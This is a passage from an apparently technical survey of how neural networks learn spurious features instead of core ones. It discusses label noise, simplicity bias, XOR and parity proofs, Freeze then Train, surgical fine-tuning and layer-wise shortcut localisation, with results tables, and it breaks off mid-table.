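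When the core noise was smaller than the spurious noise, ERM improved the probe's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. As the core noise rose or the spurious noise fell, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points, meaning that training left the network with worse features for the task than it started with.

Wrong labels could also do damage in a way the theory doesn't cover, because a large network can memorize them. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell when the spurious noise decreased and the core noise stayed the same. But less spurious noise also means that the digit is misleading in fewer images, so in this experiment making the spurious feature cleaner is the same as making the spurious correlation stronger. Fine-tuning can also harm pretrained features without added noise. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*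 (2022) attributes such harm to training that changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar inputs.

On Waterbirds, ERM raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no added noise and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. ERM already lowered accuracy at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise of 5%. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stayed positive, even with core noise well above the spurious noise of about 6%.

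Dominoes is a better test of the theory than Waterbirds, where the conditions are harsher than the theory assumes. To keep the spurious noise at 5%, Ye and colleagues flipped equal numbers of majority and minority labels within each class. At 10% core noise, this flips the labels of practically all 240 minority images. Every waterbird on land is then labeled "landbird", and no image remains in which the label fits the bird but not the background. Such examples always exist in the linear model, because the two kinds of noise are independent.

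Errors spread evenly over the dataset are less extreme, because they also make the background a worse predictor. If 30% of all Waterbirds labels are wrong, the bird contradicts the label in 30% of the images and the background in 32%. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. One of their baselines was KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours and then retrains the last layer. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% without added noise to 68.9% with it. Jo and colleagues note that earlier results for this method were much better because the underlying network had been trained on clean labels.

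Jo and colleagues' own method reached 85.3%. It trains the whole network once, giving more weight to training images whose pretrained features resemble those of correctly labelled minority images. When they mislabelled 60% of the minority images and no others, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%, while their method scored 78.3%. On Waterbirds, those mislabelled images make up only about 3% of the training set. They didn't probe the features separately, so the wrong labels may have harmed the features, the last layer or both.

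### Freeze then Train

If labels can lead a network to neglect the core feature, one remedy is to keep some features that the labels had no part in choosing. The method that gave Ye and colleagues' paper its title does this in three steps:

1. Pass the training images through a pretrained network and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which its features vary most. Freeze these as a fraction p of the final features, usually a quarter.
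2. Train a second copy of the pretrained network by ERM to supply the remaining features, with a last layer that receives both sets.
3. Retrain the last layer on data without the spurious correlation.

The worked example shows why this can help. When the spurious feature is the cleaner one, ERM's feature is proportional to x_c + 9·x_s. PCA ignores the label, and its first feature is roughly proportional to x_c + 1.05·x_s. Subtracting 1.05 times the ERM feature from nine times the PCA feature leaves 7.95·x_c, with no spurious part. On its own, the PCA feature would give a retrained error of about 0.05 in both columns of the earlier table, compared with ERM's 0.27 in one column and 0.0056 in the other.

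With only two inputs, any second mixture would be enough. Ye and colleagues prove that in higher dimensions PCA can provide the mixtures needed, so that the retrained error approaches the optimum for almost all noise levels. The proof assumes that the core signal lies in a few directions with more variance than the noise, and that PCA keeps more features than the number of those directions. If the core feature is too subtle for PCA or any other label-free method to find, they expect Freeze then Train to do no better than ERM.

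The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, with p set to a quarter.

| Dataset | Core noise | ERM | Freeze then Train | Pretrained features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Waterbirds | 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 0% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | 10% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

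On noisy Waterbirds, Freeze then Train beats ERM by almost five points, but the pretrained features do slightly better without any training on the dataset, so the method helps there by preserving them. Under heavy noise, combining both kinds of feature beats using either kind alone on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, and the lead over ERM on CelebA is less than a point. Freeze then Train averages 78.1% over the 25 Dominoes settings, about four points more than ERM.

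These scores aren't comparable with the usual worst-group figures, because Ye and colleagues used two groups defined only by the spurious feature instead of the usual four, which flipped labels make unreliable. On Waterbirds, a classifier that always predicts "landbird" scores 77.8% in both groups. One of the robust training methods they compared, which concentrates on high-loss examples, scored exactly 77.8% at every noise level from 6% up, so it had probably stopped distinguishing the birds. On their version of CelebA, a classifier that used only gender would score 82% on women and 98% on men, so the CelebA results are weak evidence about how well any of these networks represent hair colour.

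Freeze then Train also helped on datasets without added noise. After the last layer was retrained on the new domain, the method averaged 94.1% on PACS, compared with 91.7% for ERM, and led by two to three points on Office-Home and VLCS. Part of this gain could come from model size, because Freeze then Train uses two feature extractors and ERM uses one.

### What the linear model leaves out

The model doesn't explain the original failure on Waterbirds. With no core noise, α is 1, and a network trained on unlimited data would ignore the background. Real networks still use the background, and a few mislabelled birds can hardly account for that. The explanation based on memorization and feature scale requires a limited training set, but this model assumes unlimited data.

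Limited data can also make label noise more harmful. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that label noise makes a classifier that can memorize its training examples rely more on the spurious feature. In the paper's simulation, label noise raises error on the minority much more than on the majority. Collecting more data reduces both errors.

The test data in the linear model are unusually easy for retraining. The spurious feature shrinks to its noise, as if every test bird had a nearly blank background. In the Waterbirds test set, the backgrounds are as vivid as in training but no longer correlate with the label. If x_s in the worked example kept its full training variance but became independent of the label, the retrained error in the first case would be 0.012 instead of 0.0056. In the second case it would be 0.54, hardly better than always predicting zero.

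The comparison of noise levels also applies to a somewhat more realistic network. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a small convolutional network trained to classify data in which each feature disagrees with the label at a fixed rate. They proved that ERM learns both features, and that the spurious feature grows faster than the intended one at every step if it disagrees with the label less often. However, their main theorem assumes a linear activation.

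Nonlinear networks may mix the features much less. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s and found that separate groups of neurons learned the core and spurious features. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. In such a network, the last layer receives the two features nearly unmixed, and the lower bound's assumption that only one combination reproduces the core signal may not hold. The linear model also treats both features as equally easy to compute, so it can't show how a simple spurious feature delays learning a complex core feature.

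## How a spurious feature can slow or block the learning of the core feature

Unlike the linear model, a real network has to compute its features from pixels or words, and some features take more computation than others. When the spurious feature is much simpler than the core feature, a network trained with ERM may learn the core feature late or not at all.

### Networks that ignore complex features

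Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. Their linear feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts. Each example in their main dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and any one of them determined the label.

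To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab features together changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. Three types of network behaved this way, as did a wide network given 249 complex features and one simple one. The same networks reached 100% accuracy with the slabs when the linear feature was missing, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

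Four large image networks likewise relied entirely on the digit in pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In one dataset, the linear feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the 7-slab features 100% of the time. The networks still used only the linear feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. Their training accuracy was 98% to almost 100%, so they must have memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature couldn't classify. These results held across an extensive search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

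Scrambling a feature shows whether the network's output depends on it, but even if the output doesn't, the network could still represent the feature internally. A theorem by Shah and colleagues addresses the representation more directly by describing the hidden units' weights. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and −1 or +1 for the other. After a fixed number of training steps, every hidden unit has a large weight on the linear feature, but its weight on the slab feature has barely changed from its tiny random starting value.

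Retraining the last layer could not repair such a network. On nearly every input, the linear feature determines which hidden units are active, and the active units respond linearly to the slab feature. A weighted sum of these responses is also linear, so it can't separate a slab value of 0 from both −1 and +1. This is a failure of feature learning at that stage of training, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

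It is hard to know how far these results apply to photographs, where a bird's complexity can't be measured by counting slabs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

### Features that become harder to decode

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these properties always went together, and either one was enough to predict the label. They then fitted linear probes to the networks' representations, using pictures in which the properties were unrelated.

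After training, one property was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which matches the order for probes on untrained networks. Training sometimes made the harder property less decodable than it had been before, even though that property predicted the label perfectly.

Their second experiment used strings of 32 bits. The easy feature depended only on a weighted sum of the first half. The hard feature was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits in the second half, which is true when exactly one of them is on. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. A five-layer network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

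A probe could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples did little better than a linear one. But linear probes could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that didn't predict the label. The network had kept much of the raw information but hadn't computed the XOR from it, so by the definition used here it had not learned the feature.

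These networks were trained on only 256 examples, and more data might have helped them learn the hard feature. When the easy feature was much less reliable, matching the label 65% of the time, the network learned it first but then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. Hermann and Lampinen also stress that suppressed features often remain partly decodable.

### A proof for exclusive-or

The 2026 paper *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows this competition through training. Each input is a list of d entries, x₁ to x_d, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are equal. The spurious feature, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, and the other entries are random. In Waterbirds, λ would be 5%.

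The spurious feature is easier because x₃ predicts the label by itself. Neither x₁ nor x₂ does, so the network gets no useful information from them until it combines them. The network has p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) · Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ are neuron j's input weights and aⱼ is its output weight. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step, so the network can't memorize anything. For each neuron, the proof tracks the spurious weight, which is its weight on x₃, and the core weight, which measures how well its weights on x₁ and x₂ fit the XOR. Training goes through three stages:

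1. **Sign alignment.** A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score for the label +1. Since x₃ is usually +1 for that label, training pushes the neuron's spurious weight up. It pushes the spurious weight down in neurons with a negative output weight. Very soon, the two weights have the same sign in every neuron.
2. **Exponential growth.** The two weights now reinforce each other, since the larger one is, the faster the other grows. The core weight can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Before long, x₃ alone decides the prediction for nearly every input.
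3. **Suppression.** In the gradient, an example with margin m counts in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). Majority examples now have a positive margin of about γ, and minority examples have a margin of about −γ. As γ grows, the majority examples hardly count any more. The minority examples still count almost fully, but there are too few of them to teach the network the XOR.

Under the theorem, accuracy after about (log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for some positive constant C. These accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d increases. Glasgow showed earlier that SGD can learn the XOR in about that many steps when there is no spurious feature, so the time limit alone doesn't explain the failure. A new last layer wouldn't help here either, because x₃ determines which neurons are active, and the active ones are linear in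 x₁ and x₂.

The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. The reason is that the spurious weight changes at each step in proportion to

1/(1 + e^γ) − λ

The spurious weight therefore grows only while the first term, the influence each majority example still has, is larger than λ, the minority's share of the data. By the end of the period the proof covers, γ is about log log d, so the first term is about 1/log d. If λ were larger than that, the spurious weight would already have begun to shrink.

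The theorem applies to data in which exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. It also assumes small initial weights and large batches, and it doesn't rule out that the network learns the XOR later.

### When exceptions keep a fixed share

If λ stays constant, the spurious weight stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). At that point, each majority example is weighted by λ and each minority example by 1 − λ, so each group has a total influence of λ(1 − λ). The two groups push the spurious weight in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. But they push the core weight in the same direction, with a combined effect of 2λ(1 − λ).

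Without a spurious feature, every example would start with weight ½. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the push toward the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), a factor that Qiu and colleagues had derived in *Complexity Matters* (2024). This slows the learning of the core feature, but the push never disappears.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long the core weight takes to overtake the spurious weight in a simplified single neuron. If the core weight is c when the spurious weight settles, the number of steps is

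log(√γ / c) / (2λ(1 − λ) · γ · η)

The table evaluates this for c = 0.001 and η = 0.05, which roughly match the settings of their simulations.

| Exceptions (λ) | Margin γ where the spurious weight settles | Push toward the core feature, relative to no spurious feature | Steps until the core weight overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 75% | 340 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% | 370 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 530 |
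| 1% | 4.6 | 4% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 11,400 |

The formula's trend is more trustworthy than its numbers, because the formula assumes that one neuron learns both features. The core weight then benefits from the large output weight already built up in learning the spurious feature. In the simulations, different neurons learned the two features, and a neuron that starts learning the core feature with a small output weight should take longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate suppression with λ = 10%, where the formula predicts a fairly quick recovery.

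In simulations with larger λ, several neurons began to learn the XOR around step 500 and put little weight on x₃, while others kept relying on it. The larger λ was, the more neurons learned the XOR, and eventually the network classified both groups perfectly. Even then, it still retained some of the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this preliminary evidence, since they have no full proof for constant λ.

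### Learning the core feature in separate neurons

Qiu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a wider range of experiments. As features, they used parities, which extend XOR to more bits, and "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one term at a time. They trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on a steady supply of new examples and measured how long it took to learn the core feature.

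Parities of more bits are harder to learn. With n input bits, the initial training signal for a parity of k bits shrinks roughly like n^(−(k−2)/2). If the spurious feature is a four-bit parity and the core feature a ten-bit parity, the spurious feature's initial signal is about n³ times as strong, slightly reduced by the exceptions to the correlation.

Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training took much longer. Even when the features agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

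The network learned the core feature with neurons that had not specialized in the spurious one. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that neurons already committed to the spurious feature receive no gradient toward the core feature. A small network could therefore commit all its neurons to the spurious feature and never learn the core one. In a larger network, having separate neurons for the two features is convenient for last-layer retraining, which helped most early in training.

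The spurious feature remained decodable long after the network had learned the core feature, though it partly faded when the correlation was weak, with the features agreeing only about 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues explain this by finding the spurious margin that minimizes the loss for a given core margin. They write that this spurious margin would fall to zero if the core margin could grow indefinitely. But their loss formula gives a limit of ½ · log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is again the share of exceptions, which is half the value before the network learned the core feature. The spurious feature's share of the output would become negligible, but minimizing the loss would not remove it.

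With parities, the network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later, but with staircases it learned parts of both at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which assumes that the examples an early version of the network gets wrong are mostly minority examples. On the staircase data and a harder version of Dominoes, the examples it selected overlapped poorly with the true minority, and giving them more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

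### When the spurious feature is stronger

A network can also favor a spurious feature over the core feature because the spurious one is stronger, even if it is no simpler. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) models each input as a set of patches in no fixed order. One patch contains the core feature with strength β_c, another contains the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest are noise. The spurious feature matches the label in a fraction α of the examples.

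Their small convolutional network cubes the response of each filter. As a result, a filter's weight u on a feature grows at each step by about

η · A · u²

where A is at most β_c³ for the core feature and at least (2α − 1) · β_s³ for the spurious one. Growth of this kind starts slowly and then explodes. Suppose that α is 0.95, both weights start equal, and the core feature is half as strong as the spurious one. When the spurious weight explodes, the core weight has grown by only about 16%.

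Deng and colleagues prove that at the end of this period, the network has learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core feature. In a simulation with α = 0.98, ERM had 97.7% accuracy on average and 0% on the worst group. When they made the core feature stronger than the spurious one and kept the same imbalance, ERM learned the core feature.

The theorem covers only the time until the network has learned the spurious feature, and the delayed learning in the other experiments comes after that, so the theorem does not directly conflict with the results on separate neurons. Deng and colleagues also suggest that ERM fails to learn the subtler features of the birds in Waterbirds. DFR's high score on Waterbirds, which appears in their own results table, contradicts this.

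They used the theory to design a training method, progressive data expansion, that gets the network to learn the core feature first. Training starts on a small group-balanced subset, where the pushes toward the spurious feature cancel out. The remaining data is then added gradually, while the optimizer's momentum, a running average of past gradients, keeps pushing toward the core feature. Worst-group accuracy in the simulation was 93.0%, compared with 74.2% when all the remaining data was added at once, which suggests that it matters which feature the network learns first.

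The real datasets are weaker evidence for this. On Waterbirds the method reached 90.3%, but it had already reached 86.0% after the balanced stage, so most of its gain over ERM's 70.0% came from balancing.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give more direct evidence that a network learns the background first on Waterbirds. They recorded a ResNet-50's outputs during training for landbirds on land, using the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird. They also prove that, in networks whose features barely change in training, minority examples are misclassified on average at first if β_s · (2α − 1) is larger than β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the correlation. For a 95% correlation,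 this condition holds when the spurious feature is more than about 11% stronger than the core feature.

### Which conditions favour each outcome

The core feature predicts the label perfectly in all of these experiments except Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings, so the noise condition from the linear model can't explain why the network relies more on the spurious feature. The outcome depends mainly on how often the spurious feature is wrong, how much easier or stronger it is than the core feature, and how long the network trains.

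| Spurious feature | Exceptions in training | Training | Likely result for the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much simpler or stronger | None, or a vanishing share | Any length tested | Not learned, so a new last layer can't help |
| Much simpler or stronger | A small fixed share | Short | Barely learned |
| Much simpler or stronger | A small fixed share | Long, with plenty of new data and spare neurons | Learned late, while the spurious feature remains |
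| Similar or weaker | A sizeable share | Moderate | Learned early, sometimes alongside the spurious feature |

Last-layer retraining reliably has core-feature information to use only in the cases in the third and fourth rows. The Dominoes probes fit this pattern. For cars and trucks, they did no better than the control at 100% correlation but clearly better at 99%. Adam's advantage over SGD on the same kind of pictures suggests that the boundaries between the rows also depend on other training choices.

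The result in the third row depends on a supply of new minority examples, which real datasets don't have. The XOR and parity networks never trained on the same example twice, so the minority examples kept moving them toward the core feature until they learned it. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds on land can memorize them instead. Those examples then stop moving it toward the core feature, so a delay can become permanent. Qiu and colleagues found that the spurious features that slowed learning most also led to worse results on datasets of limited size.

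Pretraining can avoid the problem because the network may already have good core features before it sees the biased data, as on Waterbirds. The BERT model trained on MultiNLI from random weights had poor core features, which is consistent with it learning the simple feature first and never fully learning the complex one.

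## Which layers must change to repair different distribution shifts

If a representation lacks a good version of the core feature, at least one layer before the last has to change, but not necessarily the whole network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained networks one part at a time in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* and found that the best part to retrain depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

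### Tuning one block and freezing the rest

Surgical fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large source dataset and continues training it on a small labelled sample of the new (target) data, updating only one block of layers and freezing all other weights. Last-layer retraining is the special case in which that block is the last layer.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of distribution shift (differences between the source and target data). CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C add noise, blur, snow and other corruptions to photographs. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the classes stay the same but their members change, so a network that learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears has to recognise brown bears and polar bears. CIFAR-Flip keeps the pictures but reverses the numbering of the ten classes. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the target sample contained 100 pictures from each group.

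| Dataset | What changes | Best block | No tuning | All layers tuned | Best block tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image quality | First | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | First | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | Subtypes of a class | Middle | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Subtypes of a class | Middle | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
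| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies, because 31.7% would be a strangely low average for a choice between two classes.

Tuning one block always matched full fine-tuning but did not always clearly beat it. The lead was eight points on CIFAR-Flip, 1.9 on Waterbirds (with a standard error of 1.2 on each score), and less than one on ImageNet-C and Living-17. On CIFAR-C, the advantage of tuning only the first block also shrank as the amount of target data grew.

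Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the target images came from a new one. In FMoW, the satellite dataset, the target images came from Africa. For both, the researchers used CLIP's image network, which has an embedding layer that turns image patches into vectors, then attention blocks, then a linear classifier. They tuned it on only 100 tissue images or 62 satellite images, first with SGD and then with AdamW.

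| Part tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% | 96.2% | 41.7% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% | 96.4% | 29.2% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% | 96.9% | 41.8% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% | 95.0% | 26.7% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% | 96.6% | 46.1% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% | 96.7% | 42.6% |

With SGD, the same architecture needed changes near its input for new hospitals and near its output for new regions. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which affects the input directly, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of their buildings. With AdamW, the source network already did so well on the new hospital that there was little to repair. Tuning the last three blocks remained best for the regional shift (FMoW), but in a larger network, tuning everything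 was about as good (52.9% against 52.4%).

### Why the right layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network whose output is

f(x) = v · max(0, Bx)

The matrix B contains the first layer's weights, v contains the last layer's weights, and the maximum applies to each hidden unit separately. Suppose the network fits the source data perfectly.

If the target inputs are Ax for some invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same, replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Some common corruptions, such as blur, have roughly this form. Changing only the last layer v may not repair the network. For example, suppose every hidden unit is positive on the source data and A reverses the sign of every input. All the hidden units are then zero on the target data, so no choice of v can recover the labels.

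If the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv repairs the network exactly. Changing only the first layer, B, may not be enough. For example, if all the source labels and all the weights in v are positive and t is −1, the target labels are negative, but the output can't fall below zero whatever B is.

These examples prove only that tuning the wrong layer can fail, and neither is quite a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the birds keep their labels and the pictures look the same, but the background no longer correlates with the type of bird. This changes the best weight for each feature, which the last layer can adjust unless training has mixed the features, as happens in the linear model of Ye and colleagues.

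### How tuning every layer can lose useful features

Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning one block, even though it can make any change that tuning one block can. Their proof uses a network with two linear layers. The target data vary in directions that the source data never did, and the target sample is too small to cover all the directions in which the source data varied.

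A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the network computes

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)

In the source data, x₃ was always zero, and training ended with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). In the target sample, x₁ varies in some examples and x₃ in others, but x₂ never varies.

Tuning only the first layer leaves v at 1 and raises b₃ to 1, which makes every answer correct. Tuning both layers raises v along with b₃. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) constant, so v ends at the fourth root of 2, about 1.19. The examples that vary x₁ push b₁ down to 0.84 to compensate. Nothing corrects b₂, so the network now overstates the effect of x₂ by 19%, although that effect was correct before tuning.

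*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* analyses the same mechanism in pretrained networks that get no target data. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining supplied perfect features, b = (1, 1), but the new last layer starts at v = 0 and the training examples vary only x₁. Training v alone gives v = 1, which produces the correct answer for every input. Training both layers gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, which makes the weight on x₁ correct but the weight on x₂ 21% too low.

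The paper compares full fine-tuning with training only a linear classifier on the frozen pretrained features, across ten distribution shifts. On unfamiliar data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and the linear classifier 66.2%. On familiar data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and the linear classifier 82.9%. Fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar data in two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to replicate the original datasets closely. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap on unfamiliar data, even when the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on that data.

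The paper's remedy is to fit the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. Because the last layer is nearly right when fine-tuning begins, the features need to change very little. This method averaged 68.9% accuracy on unfamiliar data and 85.7% on familiar data, better than either step alone.

Measurements of how far features moved on Living-17 support the remedy more clearly than the mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by only slightly less, 0.0167. Fitting the last layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001. The mechanism also requires test inputs that contain something new. A waterbird on land does not, so such distortion is a less likely cause of errors on Waterbirds.

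### Whether spurious correlations need changes before the last layer

Hameed and colleagues first fitted a linear classifier to the features from every layer at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They then fitted a final classifier to only the features with the largest weights. They used balanced data for both steps.

| Dataset | DFR, worst group | Features from all layers, worst group |
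|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

This is weak evidence that the final representation is missing much. The gain on skin lesions is about the size of the variation between runs, and Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% on CelebA by retraining only the last layer. Most of the selected features also came from late layers.

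Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found larger differences by fitting a linear classifier to a single earlier layer. They chose the layer by its accuracy on shifted validation data. When they fitted the classifier to the network's original training set, using an earlier layer instead of the final representation raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. But when they fitted it to the whole Waterbirds validation set, the two layers gave practically equal accuracy, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

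So the final representation of Waterbirds pictures still contains information about the bird. The problem seems to be that training pictures from the minority groups don't reliably show where new pictures from those groups will fall in that representation. Uselis and Oh compared the distances between a group's training and test pictures with the distances among its training pictures. For the minority groups in CelebA, the mismatch was greatest in the final representation. Kirichenko and colleagues had attributed DFR's poorer results with the extractor's own training data to the same effect.

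Other datasets give better evidence that the final representation really loses information. On MultiCelebA, which has more than one spurious feature, an earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final representation by 6.3 points even with the whole validation set available. On coloured digits, an earlier layer led by 16.8 points. For these tasks, last-layer retraining alone would understate what the network had learned.

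### Where in the network the shortcut arises

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the accuracy lost by relying on spurious features. They trained networks on clean data, in which the spurious feature did not predict the label, and on skewed data, in which it almost always did. In the skewed version of Waterbirds, about one picture in 256 had a background that didn't match the bird. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1% of clean test pictures after training on clean data and 18.2% after training on skewed data.

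Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. All the blocks trained together, so each could adapt to its neighbours. The table shows how much of the extra error disappeared for a ResNet-18 divided into six blocks, the last of which is the final linear layer. The percentages are sums of the contributions they report for separate blocks.

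| Blocks trained on clean data | Extra error removed, Waterbirds | Extra error removed, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 67% | 80% |
| Last two blocks | 96% | 96% |
| First four blocks | 64% | 30% |
| Everything except the last layer | Over 99% | 94% |

The first and last rows show that the fault is hard to assign to one part of the network. Correcting only the last layer removes most of the damage, as expected if the network learns the right features but uses them badly. But correcting only the extractor removes nearly all of it, even though the last layer still trains on skewed data. The last layer therefore relies on the background only if the extractor makes it prominent enough. This fits the earlier explanation that a feature's scale affects how much weight it gets.

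Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the process as two stages, in which early blocks encode the spurious feature and late blocks "forget" the core feature. "Forget" is a little misleading for the last layer, which can't remove the core feature from the representation and can only give it too little weight. On Waterbirds, a third of the extra error remains after correcting the last layer, which is better evidence that the features themselves got worse. This result isn't directly comparable with DFR's, because the correlation here was much stronger and the figures are averages over all test pictures.

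The location also varied with the shortcut. When the researchers blended a digit into the corner of each picture as a watermark, the networks encoded it in fairly early layers. They encoded gender in CelebA mostly in the block just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers must be specific to the dataset and the architecture.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) reports a similar difference in chest X-rays. The researchers added artificial shortcuts that always matched the disease and fitted linear probes at several depths of the network. The probes became overconfident in the earliest layers when the shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, and mostly in later layers when it was a small square.

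Boland and colleagues designed a repair that acts on many layers. A teacher network trains on a small set of images without the shortcut, and a student network trains on the biased images while also matching the teacher's predictions at each depth. They tested it on images of skin lesions, using noise that matched the label 95% of the time as the shortcut. The detection rates for malignant lesions that followed the correlation and those that broke it differed by 0.96 under standard training (ERM), 0.97 under group DRO and 0.08 under their method. They report that guiding the intermediate layers works better than guiding only the final output. But they didn't compare their method with last-layer retraining, so the results don't show that the earlier layers had to change.

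Evidence of a shortcut in early layers does not by itself justify retraining them. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests sound classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar background noise and finds a 5 to 10 point accuracy gap between the two at every layer of a small network, including the first. But the first layer of any network will contain information about the background, because the background is part of the recording.

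### What the best repair reveals about the fault

Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, so they knew where the fault was. They then tuned each block in turn.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
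| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
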